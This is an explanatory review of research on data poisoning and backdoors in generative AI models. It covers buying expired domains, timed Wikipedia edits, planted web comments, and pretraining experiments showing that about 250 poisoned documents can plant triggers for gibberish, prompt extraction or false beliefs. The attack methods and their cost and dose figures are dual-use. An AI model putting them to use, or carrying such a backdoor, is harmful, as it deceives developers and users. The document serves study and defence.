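# Data poisoning and backdoors in generative AI models: what researchers have demonstrated and what has happened in practice

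## What poisoning and backdoors are, and what would count as a confirmed compromise

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, sound or computer code. Developers train a model on a very large collection of examples, adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine what it does, until its output resembles the examples. Anyone who can influence the examples, or change the weights directly, can influence how the model behaves.

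Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may simply want to make the model worse at everything, but much of the research concerns backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase. Otherwise the model works normally. Researchers described backdoors in image classifiers in 2017 and extended the idea to models that write text within a few years. As of early 2024, nobody had publicly confirmed a high-profile case outside research.

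### How developers build a language model, and where an attacker could interfere

A large language model, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, goes through several rounds of training before the public uses it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists six stages: data collection, pretraining, post-training, integration into a product, deployment, and updates after deployment. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because the data, code and intermediate versions of the model from every stage of training are public (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

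Pretraining is by far the largest training stage. The model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from sources including crawled data and academic PDFs. An attacker doesn't need to break into anything to poison this data, because anyone can publish a web page and a crawler may collect it. Some datasets are also distributed as lists of web addresses. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that an attacker may be able to buy a domain on such a list and replace its content.

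The Olmo team then trained on a further 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, a step they call midtraining. The same handful of poisoned documents would be about 59 times more concentrated in this smaller set than in the full pretraining data.

Post-training turns the base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and is rewarded for those that score well. Post-training took about 9 days for the larger Olmo 3 model, compared with about 47 for the earlier stages. Developers watch this data more closely, but they often depend on many people to supply it, and any contributor could slip in bad examples. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation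 Models* (2026) describes a less obvious attack on the reward model, a second model that learns to score answers. Poisoned examples teach the reward model to give the wrong score whenever a trigger phrase appears, and the language model learns the same flaw because it is trained to get high scores.

When developers release a model, they either keep the weights and offer access to the model, or publish the weights. Published, or open-weight, models are shared through model hubs, which are public sites for sharing models and datasets. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) puts downloads of the top four models on one such hub, Hugging Face, at over 250 million. An attacker can alter the weights of an existing model without touching its training data, then offer the altered model to others.

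Developers then combine the model with other software to make a finished product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat interface, content filters and web access. Many systems use retrieval, looking up outside documents while answering, and some act through tools such as a browser. An attacker can plant text in the material a system looks up without changing the model's weights. Updates after release can expose the model to the earlier routes of attack again, because developers may train it further on user feedback and new data.

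Researchers disagree about how practical these routes are. He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, reviewed existing attacks and found that most assume the attacker can inject or modify data, an assumption they consider poorly justified. Developers filter web text for safety and quality, supervise the creation of post-training data, and typically do not disclose what they use. An attacker who does insert poisoned data can't control what happens to it afterwards, and later training may dilute its effect. He and colleagues expect preference learning, for example, to weaken poison introduced during instruction tuning. Their argument about access seems stronger for post-training than for pretraining, because developers can't stop strangers from writing on the web, and He and colleagues themselves identify web crawling as a weak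 spot. On dilution, however, Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which backdoors in pretrained models persisted through later fine-tuning or additional safety training.

### How researchers measure an attack

Each experiment rests on a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to know, have access to and want. A key number in the results is the poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker controls. Even a small rate can amount to a lot of text. One millionth of 5.9 trillion tokens is 5.9 million tokens, the length of several dozen novels.

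The attack success rate is the share of tests containing the trigger in which the model does what the attacker intended. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) formally defines it for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, as the probability Pr(f(x) = t) that the model f assigns a triggered input x to the attacker's chosen category t. The attacker wants this probability to be high, for example above 90%, and wants the model's clean accuracy, its accuracy on inputs without the trigger, to stay the same.

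A hypothetical example shows why backdoors are hard to catch. An attacker has poisoned a company's model for summarising customers' emails so that, whenever an email contains a certain meaningless code, the summary says the company has approved a refund. The company tests the model on 1,000 ordinary emails and finds 918 good summaries. An unpoisoned model would have produced 920. In a test of that size, chance alone can move the score by more than a percentage point in either direction, so a difference of 0.2 points gives the company no reason to suspect poisoning.

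The attacker runs a different test, on 200 emails that contain the code. The poisoned model announces the refund for 190 of them, an attack success rate of 95%, while the unpoisoned model announces it for none. The company can't run this test because it doesn't know the code. If the code appears in one genuine email per million, a test set of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of including it. For a 95% chance of seeing the code at least once, the company would have to read the summaries of about three million emails, and it might still mistake the one strange result for an ordinary error. According to NIST's glossary, a trigger such as this code must be rare in normal operation so that it neither makes the model less useful nor makes users suspicious.

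### From image classifiers to generated text

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) reported the first backdoor experiments. In one, a network was trained to read handwritten digits after copies of some training images were added with a bright mark in the corner and a false label. It misread 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for a normally trained network. When the mark was present, the poisoned network gave the attacker's answer more than 99% of the time.

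They then tested American street signs, using a Post-it-sized sticker as the trigger. The network classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean images stayed within about three percentage points of the original network's. A real yellow note on a stop sign near their office also triggered the error. The effect persisted after some retraining. When the researchers adapted the network to Swedish signs using clean data, its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary images and 61.6% on images with the trigger.

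To explain how one set of weights can hold both behaviours, Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two networks side by side, one that performs the normal task and one that detects the trigger, with a final layer that lets the second network's output override the first's. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, but training on poisoned data can produce weights that do both jobs in a single network. In the street-sign network, the researchers found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the image.

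*BadNets* assumes a powerful attacker, who trains a network for a paying customer or supplies one that the customer downloads. The customer checks only its accuracy on held-out data. In the same year, Chen and colleagues studied face recognition and assumed a much weaker attacker, such as an insider who can only add a few training samples and knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. About 50 poisoned samples among some 600,000, or less than 0.01%, were enough for a success rate above 90%. The trigger could be a physical object, such as a particular pair of reading glasses that made the system identify the wearer as someone else.

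Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, added 50 poisoned examples to the training set of a model that classifies text as positive or negative. The model then frequently classified inputs containing "James Bond" as positive. They also attacked models that generate text. A poisoned language model wrote negative passages when prompted with "Apple iPhone", and a poisoned translation system translated "iced coffee" as "hot coffee". The poisoned examples did not mention the trigger phrase, so searching the training data for it would not have found them. Later researchers used a wider range of triggers, and *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists whole sentences and writing styles among them.

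An attack's success is also harder to score when the model generates text. A classifier either gives the target label or does not. With a language model, the attacker may want a fixed string, which is easy to check, or a quality such as an insulting tone, which requires devising a measure of whether an answer qualifies. Fendley and colleagues call the first a concrete task and the second a meta-task. An 80% success rate on one is not obviously comparable with 80% on the other.

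### Attacks on training and attacks on a finished model

Reports on AI security use the word "poisoning" loosely. Fendley and colleagues found that specialists also differ, with some reserving it for tampering with data and others including tampering with the training procedure. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues separate attacks during training from attacks on a model already in use, and identify what the attacker controls in each case. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), a catalogue from the Japanese AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan), adds a separate category for poisoned reference material. Together, the two sources give the following division.

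| Attack | What the attacker controls | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Part of the training data | Yes, through training |
| Model poisoning | The weights or the training procedure | Yes |
| Knowledge poisoning | Reference documents the system retrieves | No |
| Indirect prompt injection | Web pages, emails or files the model reads, with instructions hidden in them | No |
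| Direct prompting, including "jailbreaks" that defeat a model's restrictions | The user's own message | No |
| Evasion | Small changes to an input that cause a wrong output | No |

Backdoors don't quite fit this scheme. The attacker plants one during training, but it has no effect until the trigger appears in use, so Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks on classifiers as requiring control during both training and use. This is true when the trigger is a secret code, but less true when it is a phrase like "James Bond", which ordinary users will type without the attacker's help.

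### Four conditions for a confirmed compromise

Many events in the table could do serious damage without showing that anyone has corrupted a generative model in the wild. The term *confirmed compromise* is therefore kept for cases that meet four conditions:

1. Someone changed the model's learned behaviour, through its training data or directly in its weights.
2. That party was hostile, acting against the model's developer or its users. Accidents and authorised research do not qualify.
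3. The model was a generative one in real use.
4. The developer has acknowledged the change, or independent evidence establishes it.

A proof of concept, in which researchers demonstrate that an attack works, fails the second condition and usually the third, regardless of its success rate. It shows what an attacker could do under a given threat model, but not whether anyone has done it. Vassilev and colleagues make the same distinction elsewhere in their taxonomy, noting that researchers' bypasses of commercial malware and email filters "did not result in attacks in the wild".

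Software breaches generally fail the first condition. An intruder may steal a model's weights or its users' data without changing how the model behaves. Malicious code inside a model file can likewise attack the computer loading it and leave the model's behavior unchanged. Both NIST and AISI Japan leave conventional intrusions to ordinary cybersecurity, and AISI Japan gives the example of a model stolen through a flaw in a network device. A breach can still lead to a compromise if the intruder uses the access to alter training data or weights. Confirming that compromise would require proof of the alteration as well as the intrusion.

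Prompt injection also leaves the model's weights unchanged. For example, an assistant might read a web page that contains hidden instructions and follow them. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. Once the page is removed from the input, the model behaves as it did before. Poisoned documents in a retrieval store can mislead many users for months, but they also stop working when somebody deletes them. The conditions concern what changed rather than how much harm resulted, so either attack might do more harm than a real backdoor. The classification could change if a developer later trains on the affected conversations, because the planted text could then alter the weights. Evidence for that would have to come from the retrained model, with the original page or document absent.

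The fourth condition is much easier to meet for open-weight models than for closed ones. Anyone who knows the trigger can try it on the suspect file and on a clean original, and compare the results. Outsiders who use a closed model see only its outputs, and a strange answer could come from its training, the operator's hidden instructions, a retrieved document or an ordinary error. The developer could tell these causes apart using the weights and training records.

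## Measurements of whether outsiders can get data into a training set

In most poisoning experiments, the researchers put the poison in the training data themselves. For years, few people tried to find out whether an outsider could do the same. In the slides for his talk *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini (2023) contrasted some 6,000 papers on attacking machine learning with "almost no 'real' attacks". His explanation was that researchers tend to study how much damage an attack could do without asking whether anyone could carry it out.

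*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined two ways outsiders could get data into public datasets, through expired web domains and through Wikipedia. The researchers measured both without poisoning any public dataset.

### Buying expired domains

Collections of captioned images are often too large to distribute, and sharing them also raises copyright and privacy problems. The maintainers of LAION-5B, for example, publish only a list of five billion image addresses with captions, because the images would fill several hundred terabytes. Anyone who wants the dataset has to download the images from the original websites, often years after the maintainers did.

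By the time people download the dataset, some website owners have stopped paying for their domain names. Whoever buys a lapsed name can put any picture at the old address, so downloaders get something different from what the maintainers saw. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. The buyer can't change the captions, which are fixed in the list, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack.

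To measure how exposed ten datasets were, the researchers looked up every domain in them from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if none of the four lookups found a record, and as buyable if a registrar also had it for sale. Expired domains hosted 0.71% of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M and 6.48% of those in PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010. New datasets had the problem too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, long enough for some domains to lapse before release.

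An attacker with little money would first buy the domains that host the most images per dollar. At July 2023 prices, domains hosting 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,800 images, cost no more than $60 a year, roughly 0.15 cents per image.

An attacker who buys an expired domain can poison only the copies of a dataset downloaded afterwards, so Carlini and colleagues measured how often people still download these datasets. They bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the visitors for a year. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it contacted all six domains, requested at least 90% of the images they controlled, and made at least half of its requests to their domains for images in that dataset. LAION-400M had at least ten such downloads a month. Across all the datasets, they report more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. Their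 server answered every image request with a "not found" error.

They also checked whether anyone had already used the method. A domain that had changed owners and now served different images would be a sign of an attack. They could check for this in Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a set of 3.3 million images, because they had the original images. Among domains with more than ten images, they found one match, which belonged to a domain reseller that returned an advertisement for every request. An exact comparison flagged two more domains, but neither had changed owners.

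LAION-400M was harder to check because the researchers had only numerical summaries of its original images. By August 2022, about 183 million images no longer closely matched their summaries, and about 4.2 million domains hosted at least one changed image. The researchers looked at a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. The CC3M search is fairly convincing, but the LAION search covered so few domains that an attacker with a handful of them could easily have escaped it.

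Nearly all of this evidence concerns access to datasets, not effects on models. The exception is one laboratory test with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Carlini and colleagues trained it on their own copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, for each of their targets. For example, to make CLIP label an unrelated picture as an apple, they substituted that picture for 1,000 images whose captions mentioned apples. This worked for 60% of the targets. A similar attack made the CLIP-based safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag 90% of the chosen harmless pictures as unsafe. Since they replaced only images, an attacker evidently doesn't need to control the captions. But CLIP does not generate anything, and they trained only one model.

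Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets and suggested a standard remedy, the cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if the file is altered. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with hashes of their images. The researchers also added an option to img2dataset, the most popular download tool, that discards any image whose hash doesn't match.

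A matching hash proves that a picture is the one the maintainers saw, but not that it was harmless when they saw it. Checking hashes also throws away a lot of good data, since even resizing a picture changes its hash. Of CC3M's original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes, so the check would discard over 60% of the images still available. Carlini and colleagues say this loss is why LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional.

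People may also ignore the hashes a dataset provides. Two of the older face datasets already had hashes, but the researchers examined six popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could verify them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are absent, so it reveals no fundamental flaw. The authors replied that no large dataset of the past decade had such checks. The reply seems fair, since they were studying what an attacker could do in practice.

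### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random moment will probably be gone before anyone copies it. Developers download dumps, complete copies that the Wikimedia Foundation produces twice a month, because the site's rules forbid crawling. A bad edit that is live when the software copies the page stays in that dump permanently, even if a volunteer reverts it ten minutes later. Timing an edit to land just before the page is copied is called frontrunning.

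The attacker has to know when the software will reach a given article. Copying English Wikipedia takes nearly a day, and the software works through the articles in a fixed order at almost the same pace each time. Carlini and colleagues could therefore predict the time for article *i* from the previous dump:

t(i) ≈ t(start) + [t_prev(i) − t_prev(start)]

If the software reached an article nine hours into the last dump, it will reach it about nine hours into the next one. Wikimedia publishes the time each dump starts. The researchers inferred when the software had reached each article from which edits made it into the previous dump and which came too late. Allowing for errors at both steps, they estimated that an attacker could predict when an article would be copied to within about an hour.

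To estimate how long a bad edit would last without vandalising Wikipedia themselves, the researchers examined 18 months of past edits and identified reversions from editors' comments. About 32% of the reversions came more than an hour after the edit. An attacker must edit early enough to be included in the dump, but late enough that editors are unlikely to revert the change first. Under cautious assumptions, the researchers calculated that 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the dump if the attacker timed them as well as possible.

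Carlini and colleagues present 6.5% as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could poison, but it is more useful as the chance that one well-timed edit ends up in the dump. To poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, someone would have to edit every article during a single dump, and the researchers accept that rate limits and bans would probably prevent this. As the chance for one edit, 6.5% is probably too low, because an attacker could choose neglected articles or repeat an edit after a volunteer removed it. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, with estimates as high as 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when an article will be copied.

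Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order. If copying took 24 hours and editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, this would protect about 89.5% of articles from a randomly timed edit. Wikimedia could also hold each dump back for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this would remove 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% after five minutes. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that Wikimedia changed its timing. Neither remedy would stop an edit that looks correct to a human reader, and vandalism on a page that few people watch might outlast the delay.

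In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners issued joint guidance, *AI Data Security*. A legal summary, JD Supra's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance*, lists frontrunning and split-view poisoning among the risks the guidance describes.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much of a whole pretraining corpus an attacker could poison through Wikipedia. It multiplied the 6.5% by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the data for the early OLMo models and got up to 0.27%, which is more than the 0.1% used in most of the paper's training experiments. This is a generous upper bound because it keeps the earlier assumption that someone edits every article, and it treats 6.5% of articles as 6.5% of the text, as if the attacker's words filled each poisoned page.

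The estimate also depends heavily on the corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus for the newer Olmo 3 models. The same multiplication then gives about 0.004%, or one document in 23,000. This is a share of documents, while the earlier result is a share of text, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, an attacker who relied on Wikipedia alone would probably reach much less of the newer corpus.

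### When the dataset is secret

Carlini and colleagues could work out exactly which pages to poison because the datasets they studied are public. Companies that build the leading models rarely reveal what they train on, which is one reason He and colleagues object to the usual assumption that attackers have access to the training data. Their table of earlier work covers every stage from pretraining to agents, and the attacker has partial or full access to the data in every study listed. They do not apply this criticism to Carlini and colleagues, whose work they describe as the kind of practical demonstration the field needs.

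An attacker's job is harder when the developer keeps its data collection and filtering secret. The attacker can't look up which addresses the developer will visit, can't test content against the real filters, and doesn't know which sources the developer will repeat or drop. The attacker can still post on the open web, but has to post in many places and hope that enough of the content ends up in the training set.

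Zhang, Rando and colleagues expected poison written in fluent English to pass most filters, but they didn't test this. In 2026, two groups tested whether outsiders can get data into a training set.

### How much planted text survives crawling and filtering

Graf and colleagues studied comments under web pages, which outsiders can often post without owning the site or breaking into it. They estimated the chance that a page ends up in a training corpus with an attacker's comment on it by multiplying three probabilities:

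P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(crawler's text keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text in open pretraining corpora, and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. They then simulated the attack on stored copies by replacing real comments with planted ones of about 37 words. The planted comments survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time. When they ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, 5.5% passed. Multiplied together, these rates imply that a planted comment could get through on about 0.13% of pages.

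In past training experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Graf and colleagues calculate that, at a success rate of 0.13% per page, an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get that many into the corpus. This includes pages that don't allow comments, which a sensible attacker would skip. A comment already posted on a page that Common Crawl visits has about a 4% chance (0.719 × 0.055) of reaching the corpus, so an attacker would need about 6,300 such comments.

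Posting the comments might be the hard part, since only about 23% of the pages in the researchers' breakdown of comment systems let people comment without an account. The team posted nothing on real websites, so they couldn't measure how many comments spam filters and moderators would delete. The 3.4% is therefore best read as an upper limit.

The filters removed most of the pages, but apparently not because of the planted comments. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time, not much less than the 7.2% for pages with their original comments. Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference because it compared whole pages, and a comment is only a small part of a page. The researchers also had a language model revise its comments over several rounds to get past the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival.

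Another route, advertising, failed. Advertisers can place text on thousands of sites they don't own, so Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. None contained a text advertisement, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code. The researchers then reopened 10,000 pages from their Common Crawl set in a real browser and still found no advertiser-written text that a crawler could extract.

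Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text more cleanly before training, which can remove the text a backdoor depends on. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages, a meaningless trigger word survived in 6.7% of one set, and strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of another. Claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore hinder an attacker who needs an exact trigger much more than one who only wants the model to repeat a falsehood.

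Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tracked text that people had put on the web to waste crawlers' time or spoil training data. The sources included Poison Fountain, a service that generates fluent text and computer code with deliberate errors, and Nepenthes, software that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Forum users had disclosed eight web addresses serving such material. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three of them. It stored nothing from the other five, for reasons such as a site limiting how many requests it would answer.

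The team then rebuilt the filtering steps behind three public text corpora and measured how much text of each kind would survive.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

DCLM's filters are a weaker defence than they might look, because they discard almost everything, including nearly all the unpoisoned text. An attacker would have to plant far more pages to get a fixed number through, but the poison's share of the remaining text would fall much less. Poisoned pages passed the FineWeb and C4 filters at a higher rate than ordinary web pages, partly because those filters keep English and most of the ordinary pages were not in English.

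None of the three removed text for being wrong. Most of the rejected Poison Fountain text broke a rule that most words must contain a letter, and genuine documentation breaks that rule even more often. In a test with a rebuilt crawler trap, 91.9% of the pages passed FineWeb's filters, but only 16.4% passed without the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs.

Code passed the filters most easily. The filters for StarCoder2, a code model, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Human reviewers found faults in 66.5% of a sample of the poisoned code, and still in 65.2% of the files that passed the filters. This test assumes that someone uploads the poisoned code to public repositories, since StarCoder2's developers did not collect code from web pages.

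Deduplication helped only against attackers who reused pages. One blogger's homemade trap served the same pages under many addresses, so deduplication reduced its 179 captures to 55 distinct documents. Poison Fountain generates a new page for every visit, and all 14 of its captures were different.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also looked for planted text in a finished corpus. They searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two crawls for 36 Nepenthes pages that Common Crawl had captured in 2025. They found one, a page of garbled sentences that FineWeb's language filter had scored as English with 98.5% confidence. Their rebuilt filters let through 3% of such pages, so one in 36 is about the expected rate. Commercial developers may filter more carefully, and the team had no access to their systems. They also did not train a model on this material, so the page's presence in FineWeb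 does not show that any model learned from it.

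## Experiments that poison pretraining data

An attacker who gets text past a developer's filters still needs the model to learn the intended behaviour from it and keep that behaviour through post-training. Testing this directly is expensive because researchers have to pretrain a new model for each version of the attack, so for years they mostly poisoned later, cheaper stages of training. Since 2024, several studies have poisoned pretraining data and measured what the models learned. Their results seem to conflict on how much poisoned data an attacker needs and whether larger models are easier to attack.

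### Which attacks survive post-training

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues estimated how much of a corpus an attacker could poison through Wikipedia. In the same study, they trained language models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens of Dolma, the corpus behind the early OLMo models. In the main experiments, 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million, were poisoned. The researchers then turned every model into a chatbot through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning on clean data.

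The poisoned documents looked like transcripts of conversations between a user and an assistant. An outsider wouldn't know how the developer formats conversations, so Zhang and colleagues copied the formats of five existing models, none of which matched their own chatbots' format. They tried four attacks, each in separate models.

| Attack | What the attacker wants | Trigger? | Effect after post-training |
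|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Gibberish instead of an answer | Yes | Survived |
| Context extraction | A copy of the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Survived |
| Jailbreaking | Compliance with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
| Belief manipulation | A preference for one product, or a factual error | No | Survived |

To recognise gibberish automatically, they used perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

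perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) ]

Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as gibberish if Llama 3 gave it a perplexity above 100, which means that the model gave the answer's tokens an average probability below about 1%. Poisoned chatbots produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts when the trigger was present, but were as fluent as unpoisoned chatbots when it was absent.

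For context extraction, the researchers compared their trigger with a hand-written prompt that gets unpoisoned models to reveal their instructions. The trigger extracted more text from models with over 1 billion parameters, but slightly less from the smallest model.

Belief manipulation has no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asks about the subject. Some of the poisoned data promoted false claims, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest, and the rest promoted arbitrary preferences, such as HP printers over Epson. The finished chatbots tended to favour the attacker's answers, even on questions that were not in the training data. However, Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing the probabilities of two prepared answers, and a model can give a false answer a higher probability than a true one but rarely write either.

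The jailbreaking attack failed. The trigger changed the chatbots' answers and often made them incoherent, but a safety classifier detected no consistent increase in harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour. Another possible reason is that the harmful requests in the poison came from the same dataset later used for safety training, so the chatbots had been trained to refuse very similar requests. Safety training had failed to remove backdoors in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment earlier that year, but researchers had planted those backdoors by fine-tuning.

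Only the gibberish attack was repeated with less poison. It still clearly worked at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or one million tokens.

These models were trained on only about 5% of the data in a full OLMo run, and the largest averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. Models of every size were trained on the same amount of data, so the experiment did not test whether a larger model with a larger corpus would need more poisoned data.

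### Medical misinformation

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues tested whether false medical articles in pretraining data would make a model spread medical misinformation. Eric Oermann, the neurosurgeon whose team ran the study, told NYU Langone that language models "heavily rely on unverified training data".

The team started with The Pile, a public corpus that includes text from the medical database PubMed. According to TechSpot, the three medical topics they chose appeared in about 4.5% of its documents. They had GPT-3.5 write convincing but false articles and replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one topic with them. The resulting models produced more misinformation on that topic and more harmful content on other medical subjects.

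The team then reduced the dose. Replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%, according to the paper as quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. This took 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each, which could be generated in about 20 minutes at the team's earlier pace of 150,000 articles in 24 hours. Zhang and colleagues' smallest clearly successful attack used the same dose.

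To measure the damage, the team gave the models prompts intended to draw out harmful answers and counted how many the models produced. The team also ran standard language benchmarks. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses, the scores did not change, so ordinary testing would have missed the poisoning.

It is unclear from the 4.8% figure alone whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. If an unpoisoned model gave harmful answers 10% of the time, a relative increase would raise that to about 10.5%, and a percentage-point increase would raise it to 14.8%. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the same poisoning rate, but that is a total rather than an increase. By any of these measures, the effect is much weaker than that of a trigger that produces gibberish almost every time. It may still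 matter more in practice, because patients could encounter it without anyone using a trigger.

The team also built a filter that compares a model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. It caught 91.9% of the unsafe answers, though the misinformation remains in the model.

### How 250 documents can be enough

Developers usually train larger models on more data. If an attacker has to control a fixed percentage of that data, larger models should be harder to poison because they require more poisoned text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers do need to control a fixed percentage. The researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

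The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset size. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models with each number, for a total of 72 models.

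Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger, as Zhang and colleagues had done. The researchers prompted the model with 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

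The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked on all four model sizes with 250. In Anthropic's charts, the final increase in perplexity with 250 documents was about 240 for the smallest model and about 400 to 500 for the others. With 500 documents, it was about 355 to 460 across all four sizes.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the successful dose was a tiny fraction of the largest model's training data:

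250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

13 billion × 20 = 260 billion training tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The attack took 250 documents for both models, so the percentage of poisoned data was not what mattered. The documents' 420,000 tokens made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's data. Matching that percentage in the larger model's corpus would have taken about 5,400 documents.

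The timing of the change supports this. With 500 poisoned documents, perplexity began to rise about a quarter of the way through training, after a model had trained on roughly 125 of them. With 250, the models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters began to change 55% to 60% of the way through, after roughly 140 to 150. The smaller models trained on half or double the data also changed after similar numbers of poisoned documents, despite the fourfold difference in clean text.

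More clean data did not dilute the poison, plausibly because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to make the model unlearn what the trigger means. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution that does occur.

### When the count matters and when the share does

The same team tested the idea on a different behaviour, making the model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training the public 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from a version saved halfway through its original training. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the poisoning rate.

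A model processes training data in batches and adjusts its weights after each one. The attack needed somewhat more poisoned examples in total when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the backdoor. One very long web page might therefore be less effective than many pages scattered through the corpus, which complicates the point in Anthropic's account of the study that an attacker with one page guaranteed to be in the training data could simply make it longer.

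The researchers fitted a formula to tests in which they inserted fully poisoned batches at three different points in Pythia's training:

attack success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

Here β is the amount of poison, and the formula does not include the amount of clean data. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same results. If β counts batches, which fits the size of the numbers, this formula gives a success rate of about 14% after one batch and 90% after four. Four batches contain about 4,000 examples, far more than 250. A "near-constant" number is therefore one that barely grows with the amount of clean data, and it can be quite different for another behaviour or another way of inserting the poison.

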